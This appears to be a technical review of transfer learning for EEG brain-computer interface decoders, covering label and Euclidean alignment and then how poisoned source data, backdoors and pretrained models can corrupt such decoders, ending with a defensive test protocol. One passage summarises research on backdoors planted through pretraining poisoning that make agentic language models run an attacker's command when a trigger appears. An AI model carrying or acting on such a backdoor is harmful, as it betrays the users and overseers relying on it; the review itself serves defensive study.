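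The phrase "one labelled trial per class" also makes the method sound less demanding than it is. The target user had recorded all 144 trials of the two classes, and the clustering used every one, including those on which He and Wu later tested the decoder. Nobody can look at an EEG trial and see which movement the person imagined, so in practice the label has to come from a cue. A session with cues provides labels for all trials, not only the medoids. LA as tested therefore needs fewer labels, but it doesn't obviously save the user much recording time.

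### Pairing labels at random

If the two label sets overlap, He and Wu match each shared label with itself and pair the remaining labels at random. For example, if the source classes are left hand and right hand and the target classes are left hand and feet, they pair left hand with left hand and right hand with feet. If the sets share no labels, they pair all the labels at random. They report that LA was effective with both possible pairings of two classes, but they don't give separate accuracies for each pairing.

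A random pairing works because LA replaces each class's location in the source data with a location taken from the target user. The source subjects mainly contribute the way trials scatter around a class mean. LA applies the same matrix to all source trials in a class, which preserves the Riemannian distances among them but not the relations between source classes.

Matching the class means limits what a decoder can learn from the source data. A minimum distance to mean classifier would learn almost nothing, because the aligned source class means are the same as the means of the labelled target trials. CSP computes its filters from class averages, so after LA the filters also depend almost entirely on the target user's labelled trials. The scatter of the source trials can still help the classifier decide where to put the boundary and how much weight to give each feature. With one labelled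 trial per class, however, the estimated class mean is that trial's covariance matrix, and an error in it shifts every source trial of the class.

LA needs the source labels only to sort trials into groups. He and Wu suggest using it for recordings where someone knows which trials belong together but not what the classes were. For the same reason, LA should largely undo a consistent swap of the two labels in a source dataset, like the one the contest entrant made by accident. This reasoning doesn't cover labels that are wrong on only some trials, because those errors mix the groups.

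The method assumes that the source and target have the same number of classes. If the wheelchair user wanted a third command, a source dataset with two hand classes would leave one target class without source trials. If the source had more classes than the target, the builder could drop some. The formula would also allow two source classes to move to the same target class, but He and Wu did not test this.

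### How well LA worked

He and Wu tested five combinations of source and target on the two competition datasets. All but the last split dataset 2a by class, as in the wheelchair user's case.

| Combination | Example, with classes in paired order | Number of splits | Source trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes, one shared | left hand, right hand → left hand, feet | 24 | 1,152 |
| Three classes, two shared | left hand, right hand, feet → left hand, right hand, tongue | 12 | 1,728 |
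| Two classes, none shared | left hand, right hand → feet, tongue | 6 | 1,152 |
| Three classes, deliberately mispaired | left hand, right hand, feet → right hand, left hand, tongue | 12 | 1,728 |
| Different labels and electrodes | dataset 1 → feet, tongue | 1 | 1,400 |

The fourth combination is a workaround. Dataset 2a has only four movements, so it cannot supply two sets of three with nothing in common.

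They compared LA, EA and no alignment, each with two decoders. One decoder used CSP with linear discriminant analysis. The other used tangent-space features with a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. With one class shared, EA beat no alignment on 20 of the 24 splits with CSP, but on only 14 with tangent-space features. LA beat both alternatives on all 24 splits once the target user had supplied enough labelled trials. In the mispaired test, no alignment and EA performed very poorly, while LA remained about as accurate as before, as expected if LA depends little on what the source classes originally meant.

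Three general-purpose transfer methods, applied after LA, usually raised accuracy further, but they made no significant difference in the test with different electrodes.

The statistical tests on the 24 splits with one shared class make the evidence look stronger than it is, because He and Wu treated 216 pairs of scores as independent when they came from nine people who each appeared 24 times. The test with different electrodes avoids this problem because it has one score per person, and LA still beat EA significantly there (p = 0.008 for CSP and 0.0006 for tangent-space features). Three of the seven source subjects in that test were the artificially generated ones, which supplied 600 of the 1,400 source trials, so LA evidently doesn't need all its source data to come from real people.

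The next table covers the splits with no shared class and one labelled target trial per class. Each cell gives the average accuracy in percent with no alignment, with EA and with LA. Guessing would give 50%.

| Source → target | CSP with LDA | Tangent space with SVM |
|---|---|---|
| left hand, right hand → feet, tongue | 55.5 / 56.4 / 58.8 | 54.4 / 53.1 / 56.4 |
| feet, tongue → left hand, right hand | 50.7 / 56.8 / 58.4 | 52.2 / 54.8 / 58.5 |
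| left hand, feet → right hand, tongue | 54.0 / 60.0 / 62.4 | 60.1 / 66.7 / 68.8 |
| right hand, tongue → left hand, feet | 53.3 / 61.5 / 62.2 | 56.5 / 60.5 / 64.8 |
| left hand, tongue → right hand, feet | 52.4 / 57.8 / 61.5 | 55.9 / 60.2 / 65.8 |
| right hand, feet → left hand, tongue | 51.1 / 64.0 / 70.0 | 56.7 / 64.3 / 71.8 |

LA has the highest accuracy in every cell, but some of the gains are small. In the wheelchair user's case (first row), LA's 2-point gain over no alignment with the tangent-space decoder is about three more correct answers in 142 test trials. EA made the same decoder slightly worse. An accuracy of 56.4% would not be convincing even for one person, because guessing on 142 trials usually gives between 42% and 58%. In the best case, accuracy rose from 56.7% to 71.8%. Averaged over the six splits, LA gained 2.8 points over EA with CSP and 4.4 points with tangent-space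 features.

He and Wu did not train a decoder on the target user's labelled trials alone. This is the biggest gap in their evidence, because LA also takes its class means from those trials, so an accuracy above 50% doesn't prove that the hand recordings helped. The comparisons show that LA is a better way of using the source data than EA or no alignment, but they don't show whether the source data are worth using.

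In their other tests, He and Wu list the classes in paired order. If they do so here too, the last four rows of the table pair one hand with the other, and feet with tongue. EA does best in these rows, at 58% to 67%, compared with 53% to 57% in the first two. Another possibility, then, is that EA is transferring a real similarity between imagining the left hand and imagining the right. But in the last four rows the decoder also has to distinguish a hand from another body part, which may be easier. A decoder trained only on the target user's trials would have helped to separate these explanations.

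Brain-imaging evidence offers some support for the idea that similar movements transfer best. In *Beyond Single-Source Cognitive Taskonomy*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) recordings of 23 task states. They froze the part of each model that had learned from one task, then trained the rest on 1% of the data for another task. Motor tasks transferred well to each other, particularly between the left and right versions of a movement, but helped little with most other tasks. How well tasks transferred also depended on the direction. The models filled in hidden parts of recordings rather than classifying them, so good transfer between left and right doesn't mean that a decoder could distinguish the two. For EEG, the result is at most a reason to try motor recordings first.

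### Choosing between EA and LA

In 2025, Wu recommended EA when the source and target label spaces are the same, and LA when they differ. For different label spaces, he cited CSP accuracies of 51.1% with no alignment, 64.0% with EA and 70.0% with LA. These figures come from the last row of the table above, which has the largest gain of the six rows, so a builder should expect a smaller gain.

Wu replaced EA with LA in his best pipeline for left-hand and right-hand imagery, where the source and target label spaces were identical, and accuracy fell sharply. He attributes this to the difficulty of estimating a class mean from a few labelled trials. A drop is also to be expected because, when the source subjects performed the same tasks, the locations of their classes after EA are useful, and LA replaces them with a noisy estimate. EA reached 81.6% without any labelled target trials and 84.0%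 with 20, so the source data already accounted for most of the accuracy.

The comparison was a little unfair to LA. Wu took the labelled trials from a random continuous block rather than using the medoids, although he notes that choosing medoids makes the estimate more reliable. The test also used dataset 1, which includes simulated subjects. Still, the advice is sensible for identical label spaces, where EA needs no labels and has much more evidence behind it.

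The evidence on different label spaces is thinner and less consistent. Wu quotes results from a study that combined motor and speech imagery. EA reached 67.1% and LA 66.6% with one decoder, while EA reached 68.4% and LA 71.1% with another. A builder with partly overlapping labels should try both, because EA keeps the information about the shared class and LA discards most of it.

### CORAL and newer methods

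Correlation alignment (CORAL), a general method from outside BCI research, transforms the source features so that their covariance matrix across trials matches the target's. EA and LA instead use the covariance between electrodes within a trial. With the 253 tangent-space features of a 22-electrode recording, CORAL's covariance matrix would have 32,131 distinct entries, far too many to estimate from 144 target trials without shrinkage.

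He and Wu state that CORAL cannot be used when the labels differ, which seems too strong. CORAL uses no labels, so a builder could still run it after pairing the classes, just as they could run EA. Like EA, it uses one transformation for all classes, so it cannot correct a bad pairing. He and Wu did not include it in their experiments.

Several newer methods deal with part of the problem. *Spatial Distillation based Distribution Alignment (SDDA) for Cross-Headset EEG Classification* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses headsets with different electrodes. SDDA trains a teacher network on all the source electrodes and a student network on the electrodes that both headsets share, and pushes the student's predictions towards the teacher's. It applies EA first, and further steps align the learned features and discourage ambiguous predictions. This is better than discarding the extra electrodes,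 but it assumes that source and target have the same classes, so someone whose labels also differ would have to combine it with another method.

Pretrained EEG models don't need explicit pairing, because the builder gives them a new output layer for the target user's classes before fine-tuning. *HEAR* (2025) describes a pretrained model that accepts varying electrode layouts, and reports that it outperformed other pretrained models at transferring between hand and feet imagery in both directions. The comparison did not include LA, so a builder can't use it to choose between the two.

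*Predicting Cognitive Tasks from Single-Channel EEG through Task-Semantic Alignment* (Kanai, 2026) replaces class numbers with written task descriptions. A language model turns each description, which includes the task's instructions and required response, into a list of 384 numbers. A network then learns to turn eight seconds of EEG into a similar list. To classify a new recording, the system picks the candidate task whose list is closest. The label sets can differ in content and size, and a builder can add a class by describing it.

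On ten tasks that Kanai had reserved for evaluation, the best model reached a balanced accuracy of 30.1%, where guessing gives 10%. It used no labelled examples from the test conditions for calibration, but its training data included some of the same tasks from other studies. Nearly 70% of the score came from three tasks. The model recognised one of them 97% of the time, but the training data included recordings of the same people doing other tasks. When the candidate tasks came from the same study, performance dropped almost to chance. The model scored 50.3% at telling thinking from meditation (chance is 50%) and 34.4% at telling three driving conditions apart (chance is 33.3%). It may have partly recognised the laboratory or the equipment rather than the task, although these particular tasks may also be hard to distinguish from a single channel.

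A wheelchair user needs this finer kind of distinction, between two imagined movements recorded with the same equipment. Similar wording also doesn't guarantee similar brain activity. The descriptions of performing and imagining a movement had a similarity of 0.918, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Text-based alignment is a promising way to combine large collections of recordings, but there is no evidence yet that it could replace LA for telling imagined foot movements from imagined tongue movements.

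Kanai's results with labelled examples are more useful to a builder. In a separate development test with ten tasks, accuracy was 26.5% without examples and 34.5% with 16 examples per task from another person. With examples from the user's own recording, accuracy was 47.2% with one per task and 75.0% with 16. The test used one trained model, and the user's examples came from the same recording as the test data, so they may have helped the model recognise the recording as well as the task. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that a few more minutes of calibration could help more than adding another source subject.

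### Deciding whether to transfer at all

The evidence supports the following procedure:

1. **Establish what each label means for each source subject.** The same number can stand for different movements within one dataset, as it does in dataset 1.
2. **Train a decoder on the target user's labelled trials alone.** Keep some labelled trials from a later part of the session, or preferably another day, for testing.
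3. **If the label sets are the same, use EA.** Estimate the target user's average from trials in which the classes occur about as often as in the source data.
4. **If the sets differ but have the same number of classes, compare LA with EA.** Use several labelled trials per class where possible, and try more than one pairing.
5. **If there are no labelled trials for a class that the source lacks, collect some.** Alignment may separate the target user's trials into groups, but it cannot reliably tell the builder which group is "feet".
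6. **Keep the source data only if they improve on the decoder from step 2.**

The last step is hard because, with 40 test trials and an accuracy near 60%, the standard error is almost 8 percentage points, so a typical gain from LA would be too small to detect. The builder can test the whole procedure on public recordings of people who performed both sets of tasks, as He and Wu did. This shows whether a method tends to help, but it can't guarantee that the method will help this user. Kanai compared nine models on two sets of tasks and found almost no correlation (0.08) between their rankings.

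Harmful transfer often produces signs that the builder can check for. The clearest is that a pooled decoder does worse than one trained on the target user alone. Another is that accuracy rises when the builder removes one source subject or dataset. In one of Kanai's experiments, going from 10 to 15 additional datasets lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 points, but adding all 19 raised it above the starting level. More source data do not always help, and a drop after one addition does not prove that the new data are bad in themselves.

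Under LA, reversing the pairing should have little effect on accuracy. If the effect is large, the estimated class means are probably unreliable, and labelling different trials is likely to change the result too. A decoder that gives one answer far too often is also suspect. Kanai's best model predicted a listening task 33% of the time, although that task made up only a tenth of the balanced test, and just 12% of those predictions were right.

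The transformation matrices are also worth inspecting. If an electrode was nearly dead in a source recording, with a power of 0.0001 compared with 1 for the target user, LA will multiply its voltages by 100. The class means will match exactly, but that channel will contain little except amplified noise.

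## Where a compromised source can change the result

Anyone who can edit a source recording can deliberately cause the same distortion as an electrode that accidentally goes nearly dead. How far the damage spreads depends on which files they can access and what they know about the builder's method and the target user.

### Who could tamper with source data

| Who | What they can alter | What they probably know |
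|---|---|---|
| Dataset publisher | Every trial, label and class name in the release | The whole source dataset, and often who downloaded it |
| Contributor | The recordings and labels of one person or one laboratory | Their own data and the recording procedure |
| Annotator | Labels only | The trials they label |
| Supplier of a pretrained model | The model's weights and its pretraining data | The model, and roughly what people will use it for |

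Jiang and colleagues study a dishonest publisher who collects genuine EEG recordings, adds altered trials and offers the whole set for download. People who download such data usually fill in a form giving their affiliation, so the publisher also learns who is using the data. Jiang and colleagues argue that this could happen in practice, but they don't point to an actual case.

A single contributor controls less of the source data, although each person supplied an eighth of the source trials in the transfer from imagined hand movements to imagined foot and tongue movements. In motor imagery the labels come from the cues, so anyone who can edit the file of cue markers can change the labels, just as an annotator could.

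Bagley and colleagues describe other routes for an attack. Someone can insert false or misattributed records into a stored collection, where they look legitimate and may go unnoticed for months or years. In federated learning, contributors train on their own recordings and share only the model updates, so a malicious update can pass for an ordinary difference between people. Preprocessing software is another route, since one published EEG backdoor uses a spatial filter instead of changing the raw signal.

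Such attacks are practical because none of these people needs access to the target user. But the attacks are also limited, because a publisher typically doesn't know which classes the target user will have, how the builder will pair them with the source classes, or which decoder the builder will train.

### What tampering changes at each step

Altering a trial usually changes its covariance matrix, which changes every average that includes the trial. Shuffling the time samples leaves the covariance matrix the same, so it would not affect a tangent-space decoder, but it could ruin the trial for a convolutional network. Whether an edit matters therefore depends on which decoder the builder later chooses.

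Alignment transforms any tampering along with the signal. If label alignment (LA) doubles the first electrode's voltages and halves the second's, a pulse added equally to both becomes four times as high on the first as on the second. LA does not change the target user's trials, so the same pulse would be equally high on both electrodes when the device is in use. Euclidean alignment (EA) transforms both the source and target users' trials, but with a different matrix for each person. Only an experiment can show how much this mismatch weakens a backdoor.

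The harm from wrong labels depends on which source class the builder pairs with which target class. In the earlier example, a source subject's left-hand trials are at diag(1, 4) and right-hand trials at diag(4, 1), while the wheelchair user's means are diag(4, 1) for feet and diag(1, 4) for tongue. Suppose the builder uses arithmetic means, and someone labels a few right-hand trials "left hand", so that they make up 10% of the left-hand group. If the builder pairs left hand with feet, LA moves the mislabelled trials to about diag(12.3, 0.27), which is past the feet mean on the side away from tongue, so they should do little to confuse the two classes. If the builder pairs left hand with tongue, LA moves the same trials to about diag(3.1, 1.1), close to the real feet trials, but they are labelled "tongue".

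The pairing also limits what a backdoor attacker can plan. An attacker who relabels trials as "right hand" doesn't know whether the builder will turn that class into "feet" (forward) or "tongue" (stop). With random pairing, the attacker has a 50% chance of getting the intended command from two classes and 33% from three. The uncertainty disappears if the source and target share the attacker's class, because He and Wu always match a shared label with itself. It also doesn't matter to an attacker who would accept any malfunction.

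Finally, the builder trains the classifier on all the trials at once. With one labelled trial per class, the wheelchair user contributes 2 trials to a training set of 1,154. A poisoning rate of 5% would put about 58 altered trials in the same set. Unless the builder gives the wheelchair user's trials extra weight, they can do little to correct the classifier.

### A contaminated class mean

LA is most vulnerable to poisoned data when it averages each source class, because it uses that average to transform every trial in the class. The calculation below is an illustration, not a measurement.

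All of a source subject's left-hand trials have the covariance matrix diag(1, 4), and the paired target class, feet, has a mean covariance matrix of diag(4, 1). Someone changes 10% of the left-hand trials to diag(100, 4) by multiplying the first electrode's voltages by 10.

The arithmetic mean of the first electrode's power rises from 1 to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9. The log-Euclidean mean rises only to 100^0.1, or about 1.58. The first entry of A is the square root of the ratio of target power to source power. It therefore falls from 2 to 2/√10.9 = 0.61 with the arithmetic mean, and to 2/√1.58 = 1.59 with the log-Euclidean mean. The second entry remains 0.5.

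| Mean used | First entry of A | Untouched trials after LA | Altered trials after LA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either, no tampering | 2 | diag(4, 1) | none |
| Arithmetic, 10% altered | 0.61 | diag(0.37, 1) | diag(36.7, 1) |
| Log-Euclidean, 10% altered | 1.59 | diag(2.52, 1) | diag(252, 1) |

With the arithmetic mean, the untouched trials are misplaced too. Their Riemannian distance is 2.39 from the feet mean but only 1.71 from the tongue mean, diag(1, 4). Nine tenths of the class is therefore labeled "feet" but looks more like tongue imagery. With the log-Euclidean mean, the untouched trials are 0.46 from the feet mean and 1.67 from the tongue mean, so they are placed correctly.

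Checking that the means match would not reveal the problem, because the arithmetic mean of the first electrode's power after LA is 0.9 × 0.37 + 0.1 × 36.7 = 4, as it should be.

Much less tampering still has some effect. Changing one trial out of 72 to diag(100, 4) raises the arithmetic mean of the first power to 2.4, and LA then moves the other 71 trials to diag(1.7, 1) instead of diag(4, 1).

The log-Euclidean mean, which He and Wu use, limits the damage here but does worse than the arithmetic mean when power is far too low. If the altered trials had a first power of 0.0001, the untouched ones would end up at diag(10, 1) with the log-Euclidean mean and at diag(4.4, 1) with the arithmetic mean. Someone who knew which mean the builder used could raise or lower the power, whichever did more harm.

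EA has the same weakness, and the tampering affects both of the source subject's classes. If the subject has equal numbers of left-hand and right-hand trials, the same tampering raises the first entry of the overall average from 2.5 to 7.45. The unaltered right-hand trials then become diag(0.54, 0.4) instead of diag(1.6, 0.4), which removes most of the contrast between the two electrodes that identified them as right-hand trials.

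Both methods align each source subject separately, so one person's contaminated mean doesn't misplace anyone else's trials. This doesn't limit an attacker with access to the whole dataset. A 5% poisoning rate means 58 altered trials. If these were spread evenly across eight people, they would make up about 10% of each person's left-hand trials, the same share as in the example.

### Tampering with the target user's recording

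Someone who can alter the target user's calibration recording can corrupt the medoids, and with them LA's target class means. Suppose the feet medoid has 100 times too much power on the first electrode, which puts it at diag(400, 1). With one labelled trial per class, LA then moves all 576 left-hand trials from the eight source subjects to the wrong place.

Choosing medoids gives some protection, but with only two clusters, a few extreme trials can form one cluster, leaving the feet and tongue trials mixed in the other. The builder would then label an altered trial and use it as a class mean. If both medoids had the same label, the procedure would fall back on EA, whose average for the target user would also include the altered trials.

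This attack requires access to the user's equipment or stored files, or at least a position nearby. Bagley and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the wires of an EEG cap picked up radio signals from an antenna about three metres away, even through a wall. The equipment recorded them as brain activity, and a strong enough signal could override the user's own brain signals. The demonstration targeted devices in use, but the same interference during calibration would enter the recording from which the builder takes the medoids.

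If the builder removes source subjects one at a time, the effect of tampering with one subject's data should disappear when that subject is left out, while the effect of tampering with the calibration recording should remain whoever is left out. Repeating the calibration recording would help confirm that it was the source, but not conclusively. Bagley and colleagues point out that EEG changes between sessions with medication, time of day and electrode contact, so people may mistake gradual tampering for natural drift.

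### Why a good fit to the source guarantees little

Even without an attacker, a decoder can fit the source data perfectly and still fail on target data with the same overall distribution. *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning* (Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2021) proves this with a lower bound on the target error. Unsupervised domain adaptation means training on labelled source data and unlabelled target data. Applying EA and then training on the source subjects is a simple version of it.

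The bound concerns two classes, 0 and 1, and a model that first turns each input into features z. It uses these quantities:

- p_S and p_T are the distributions of the features in the source and the target.
- f_S(z) and f_T(z) are the probabilities that a source input and a target input with features z truly belong to class 1.
- h(z) is the classifier's output, between 0 and 1.
- e_S is the source error, the average of |h − f_S| over source features, and e_T is the target error, the average of |h − f_T| over target features.
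- D₁ is the integral of |p_S − p_T|, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they don't overlap.
- M_S and M_T are the averages of |f_S − f_T| over source features and over target features. They measure how far the two sets of true labels disagree about the same features.

The result is

e_T ≥ max(M_S, M_T) − e_S − D₁.

The proof needs only the triangle inequality:

1. For any features z, |f_S − f_T| ≤ |f_S − h| + |h − f_T|. Averaging over the target features shows that M_T is at most e_T plus the average of |h − f_S| over target features.
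2. Averaging |h − f_S| over source features instead would give e_S. Since |h − f_S| is never more than 1, switching from one distribution to the other changes the average by at most D₁. The average over target features is therefore at most e_S + D₁.
3. Together these give M_T ≤ e_T + e_S + D₁, and rearranging gives e_T ≥ M_T − e_S − D₁.
4. Starting from an average over source features gives the same result for M_S, so the larger of the two applies.

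If the true labels disagree on 30% of both domains, the source error is 5%, and D₁ is 0.1, then the target error is at least 15%. The bound could be slightly tighter, because both distributions integrate to 1 and so the change in step 2 is at most half of D₁.

A builder can measure e_S and estimate D₁ from unlabelled trials, but measuring M_S or M_T requires target labels. Many adaptation methods reduce only e_S and D₁. Mehra and colleagues combine the new bound with an older upper bound to show that when e_S and D₁ are both zero, the target error equals the label disagreement.

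The earlier example of EA with the wrong pairing is an extreme case. Both people's trials had the same distribution after EA, so D₁ was 0. The decoder could fit the source labels perfectly, so e_S was also 0. But the paired labels were opposite everywhere, so M_S, M_T and the target error were all 1.

Mehra and colleagues also construct simple two-dimensional datasets on which the same adaptation method succeeds, fails, or reaches one of two equally good solutions, only one of which works on the target. In the third case, nothing in the unlabelled data favours the correct solution. They suggest that a small amount of false information about the target labels could lead the method to the wrong one, and their poisoning experiments try to do this.

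### Poisoning experiments on digit images

Mehra and colleagues used four collections of digit images: MNIST (handwritten digits), MNIST_M (a modified version of MNIST), USPS and SVHN. Networks learned from labelled digits in one collection, the source, and unlabelled digits in another, the target. The attacker added poisoned images to the source, equal in number to 10% of the target collection, and labelled each as the next digit, so a 1 was labelled 2.

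The experiments on these digits tested four adaptation methods. DANN trains a discriminator to tell source features from target features, and trains the feature extractor to make them indistinguishable. CDAN does the same but also gives the discriminator the classifier's predictions. MCD uses the disagreement between two classifiers to detect target images that don't yet match the source. SSL adds a side task, predicting how far an image is rotated, which draws the source and target features together.

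The table gives the average accuracy in percent on USPS after transfer from MNIST. Each watermarked image is a falsely labeled source image with a faint target image of the same digit blended in at 10% or 30% strength.

| Method | No poison | Mislabelled source images | Mislabelled target images | Watermarked, 10% | Watermarked, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DANN | 92.2 | 93.4 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 39.3 |
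| CDAN | 93.9 | 92.1 | 1.9 | 92.1 | 88.7 |
| MCD | 90.0 | 88.0 | 0.7 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| SSL | 88.7 | 85.7 | 7.8 | 32.4 | 2.4 |

Mislabelled source images did little damage because the correctly labelled ones greatly outnumbered them. Mislabelled target images, however, reduced accuracy to between 0.3% and 12.3% across all four pairs of collections. Guessing among ten digits would give about 10%, so an accuracy near zero shows that the networks had consistently learned the attacker's shifted labels.

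The poisoned images are the only labelled examples that look like the target. To classify them as the attacker wants, the network has to place target 1s near source 2s. DANN's discriminator does not penalize this, because the source and target features still overlap as a whole. CDAN resisted the watermarked images better because its predictions on the target were already mostly correct, and its discriminator used them to keep matching classes together.

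In a further experiment, the attacker left every label correct but altered 1% of the training images so that their features resembled those of one chosen test image from the other class. The task was to tell 3s from 8s after transfer from MNIST (the source) to MNIST_M (the target). The attack worked considerably better with altered target images than with altered source images, which needed more visible changes. Because the attack aimed at a single test image, it would barely affect overall accuracy.

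Mehra and colleagues set the amount of poison relative to the target collection, not the source, so their poisoning rates can understate how much of the source data was poisoned. In a second group of tests, on photographs of everyday objects, one target collection was about five times as large as the source. Poison equal to 10% of the target was therefore about half as large as the clean source, or a third of the combined source data. Here even mislabelled source images hurt, reducing DANN's accuracy from 64.7% to 44.3% in one test.

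In an earlier workshop paper, *On the Effectiveness of Poisoning against Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2021) compared these results with ordinary training, where the training and test data come from the same distribution. They prove that a model's disagreement with any reference labelling on the clean data can exceed its disagreement on the poisoned training data by no more than the amount of poison added. With 10% poison, accuracy on the digits fell by only about 3%. The severe losses therefore come from the change of domain. This limit protects accuracy only if the model is flexible enough to fit the poisoned data. They also note that added poison is very effective against simple classifiers such as logistic regression, which many tangent-space decoders use.

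### What carries over to different label sets

The lower bound still holds when the source and target data have different labels. Once the builder has paired the labels, for example left hand with feet, each source trial has a target label and the proof works as before. But the builder's pairing now determines much of the disagreement M, whereas in the digit experiments the source labels meant the same thing as the target labels until the attacker interfered.

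The most damaging attack, which relied on mislabelled images from the target collection, is harder to apply here. The closest equivalent would be to hide recordings of the wheelchair user, with false labels, among the source data. A distant publisher is unlikely to have such recordings, but a clinic that shares its patients' recordings might, as might anyone with access to an earlier study in which the user took part. Recordings of another person imagining foot and tongue movements would be easier to find, but it is unknown whether they would be similar enough to the target user's.

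LA also leaves less room for this kind of confusion. In the digit experiments, training determined which source class was placed near which target class, and the poison disrupted that placement. With LA, the labelled medoids and the pairing fix the placement before training begins, so poison can affect the result only by changing the source class means and the scatter of the trials around them. The digit results therefore do not estimate how 10% poison would affect a BCI decoder that uses LA.

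A few labelled target trials make a total reversal easy to notice. A decoder that is normally right 92% of the time would get two out of two trials wrong less than 1% of the time. Smaller losses take more trials to detect. If poisoning lowered accuracy from 60% to 50%, the builder would need about 100 labelled test trials for the drop to be twice the standard error. These test trials would have to be separate from the trials that LA uses for the class means.

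### Importance weights and frozen features

Some adaptation methods change how much each source trial counts without changing the trial itself. In importance weighting, a source trial's weight is its probability in the target data divided by its probability in the source data. A common way to estimate this ratio is to train a classifier to distinguish source trials from target trials. If the two sets are the same size and the classifier gives a source trial an 80% probability of being a target trial, its weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

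Umer, Frederickson and Polikar (2018), in *Adversarial Poisoning of Importance Weighting in Domain Adaptation*, attacked this step using logistic regression and synthetic data. When the attacker had full access to the training data, adding a single point could badly distort the weights, and the damage was still significant with limited access. As with a contaminated class mean, one poisoned example can change how the method treats clean ones. The datasets were small and artificial, so the result doesn't establish that one EEG trial would do the same, but a builder who weights source subjects by their similarity to the target user should not assume that the weights will protect against poisoning.

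A builder might instead freeze a trustworthy pretrained model and use the source data only to train a final linear classifier. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested whether poisoned data could still damage image classifiers trained this way. Their attacker knew the training data, the pretrained model and the training procedure, and added altered images that kept their original labels.

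In the transfer test, the extractor was trained on ImageNet, a large image collection, and the classifier sorted CIFAR-10 images into ten categories. Without poison, the classifier's accuracy was 93.0%. Adding 1,500 poisoned images to the 50,000 clean ones lowered it to 53.7% when the attacker could change the images without limit, but these images were meaningless noise, which a simple filter would probably catch. When the attacker had to keep each image close to its original, the same attack lowered accuracy only to 88.6%. A more elaborate attack, which first worked out what features would do the most harm, lowered accuracy to 71.5%, though about a tenth of its images still had abnormally large values.

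Lu and colleagues conclude that training is more vulnerable when the extractor learned from a different data collection. The same elaborate attack reduced performance by 21.5 points in the transfer test and by only 6.3 points when the collection stayed the same. But the two tests also used different networks and pretraining methods, so the change of data may not explain the whole gap. The tests also show that freezing a clean extractor doesn't make the labelled data safe, which matters more to a BCI builder than the comparison.

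### Whether poison in a pretrained model survives

A supplier who plants a backdoor in a pretrained model may lose it when the user trains the model further on clean data, and until recently this often happened. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina et al., 2026) cites an earlier attack on image models whose attack success rate (ASR) fell from 99% to 0% when the user retrained all the layers instead of freezing some. It then describes a backdoor that is hard to trigger in the released model and becomes active when the user fine-tunes the whole model on clean data.

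In one test, an attacker used one collection of aerial photographs to put a backdoor for the class "parking lot" into a model pretrained on ImageNet, and the user fine-tuned the model on another collection. The trigger then changed the model's answer to "parking lot" on 87% of the images of other classes, compared with 18% for the best earlier attack. On tissue slides from different hospitals, the figures were 72% and 63%, both with wide margins of error.

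Jin and colleagues also report 92% on the tissue slides under a looser measure. It is looser because it also counts slides that already belonged to the attacker's class and slides that the model assigned to that class even without the trigger.

The attacker has to anticipate the kind of task and needs similar data that include the chosen class. The paper doesn't claim that the attack transfers to unrelated tasks. A supplier of EEG models could guess that many users will decode hand imagery, but would find it harder to prepare for a user with an unusual set of classes. This EEG example is a guess, since all the paper's tests used images.

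Someone who can alter only the pretraining data has less control than the supplier. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this kind of attack on language models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, then trained the models on clean data in several stages. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test requests. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the figure was 10.5%. The success rate for a single attempt cannot be higher than these figures.

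Larger models were more vulnerable. With the file path as the trigger, the backdoor worked 13.1% of the time in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests and almost never ran the command without the trigger. In a single training run with the poison reduced to 0.0005% of the text, the rare-string backdoor was much weaker but still worked on 1.4% of requests.

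These results are a reason to ask where a pretrained EEG model's data came from, but they don't show how vulnerable such a model would be. Hu and colleagues' most effective poison consisted of documents that stated the link between trigger and command in plain prose. Poison that only gave examples of the behaviour reached 3.2% with the file path and 0% with the rare string. An EEG recording can't contain such a statement, and most EEG pretraining uses no task labels that an attacker could attach a trigger to. Bagley and colleagues advise developers to assume that findings about poisoned language models apply to similarly built models of brain data until someone shows otherwise, which is a sensible precaution but not evidence that the findings do apply.

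A public model can expose its users to attack even if nobody has poisoned it. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) examines attackers who use a published EEG model to work out small changes to a user's signal that will fool private decoders built from that model, without querying those decoders. The attack alters the signal during use, so checking the training data would not prevent it.

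## Testing a transferred decoder for hidden triggers

A builder can test how readily a decoder picks up a backdoor by planting one in a private copy of the source data and measuring the result. This shows how vulnerable a particular combination of source data, alignment method and decoder would be if someone had poisoned one of the sources. It does not show whether a downloaded dataset is already poisoned, because the builder doesn't know what trigger a real attacker would have used.

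### The test protocol

The steps below follow the experiments of Jiang and colleagues.

1. Set aside one person as the target user and treat everyone else as a source subject.
2. Pick a known share of the source trials, all from outside the attacker's class. Add a weak signal to them and change their labels to the attacker's class.
3. Align the data and train the decoder exactly as for a real user.
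4. Train a second decoder in the same way on the unaltered source data.
5. Measure the balanced accuracy of both decoders on the target user's clean trials.
6. Add the same weak signal to the target user's trials from outside the attacker's class, and measure the attack success rate (ASR) of both decoders.
7. Repeat with every person as the target user, and several times with different random choices.

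The tester has to alter the data before aligning it, because a real builder downloads data that someone has already altered, and alignment then changes the trigger. A tester who added the trigger after alignment, in both training and testing, would give the decoder the same trigger every time and would probably overestimate the danger.

In step 6, the tester should also add the signal before filtering and alignment, because interference would enter at the electrodes. With Euclidean alignment (EA), the tester should compute the target user's average from clean trials. If every trial in the average contained the trigger, the alignment would partly adapt to it, whereas a real attacker might switch the signal on for only a few seconds.

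Comparing the poisoned decoder with a clean one shows how much of the ASR is due to poisoning. In the combination where Jiang and colleagues' clean decoder had an ASR of 12.5%, the poisoned one reached 33.1%, so poisoning accounts for about 21 percentage points.

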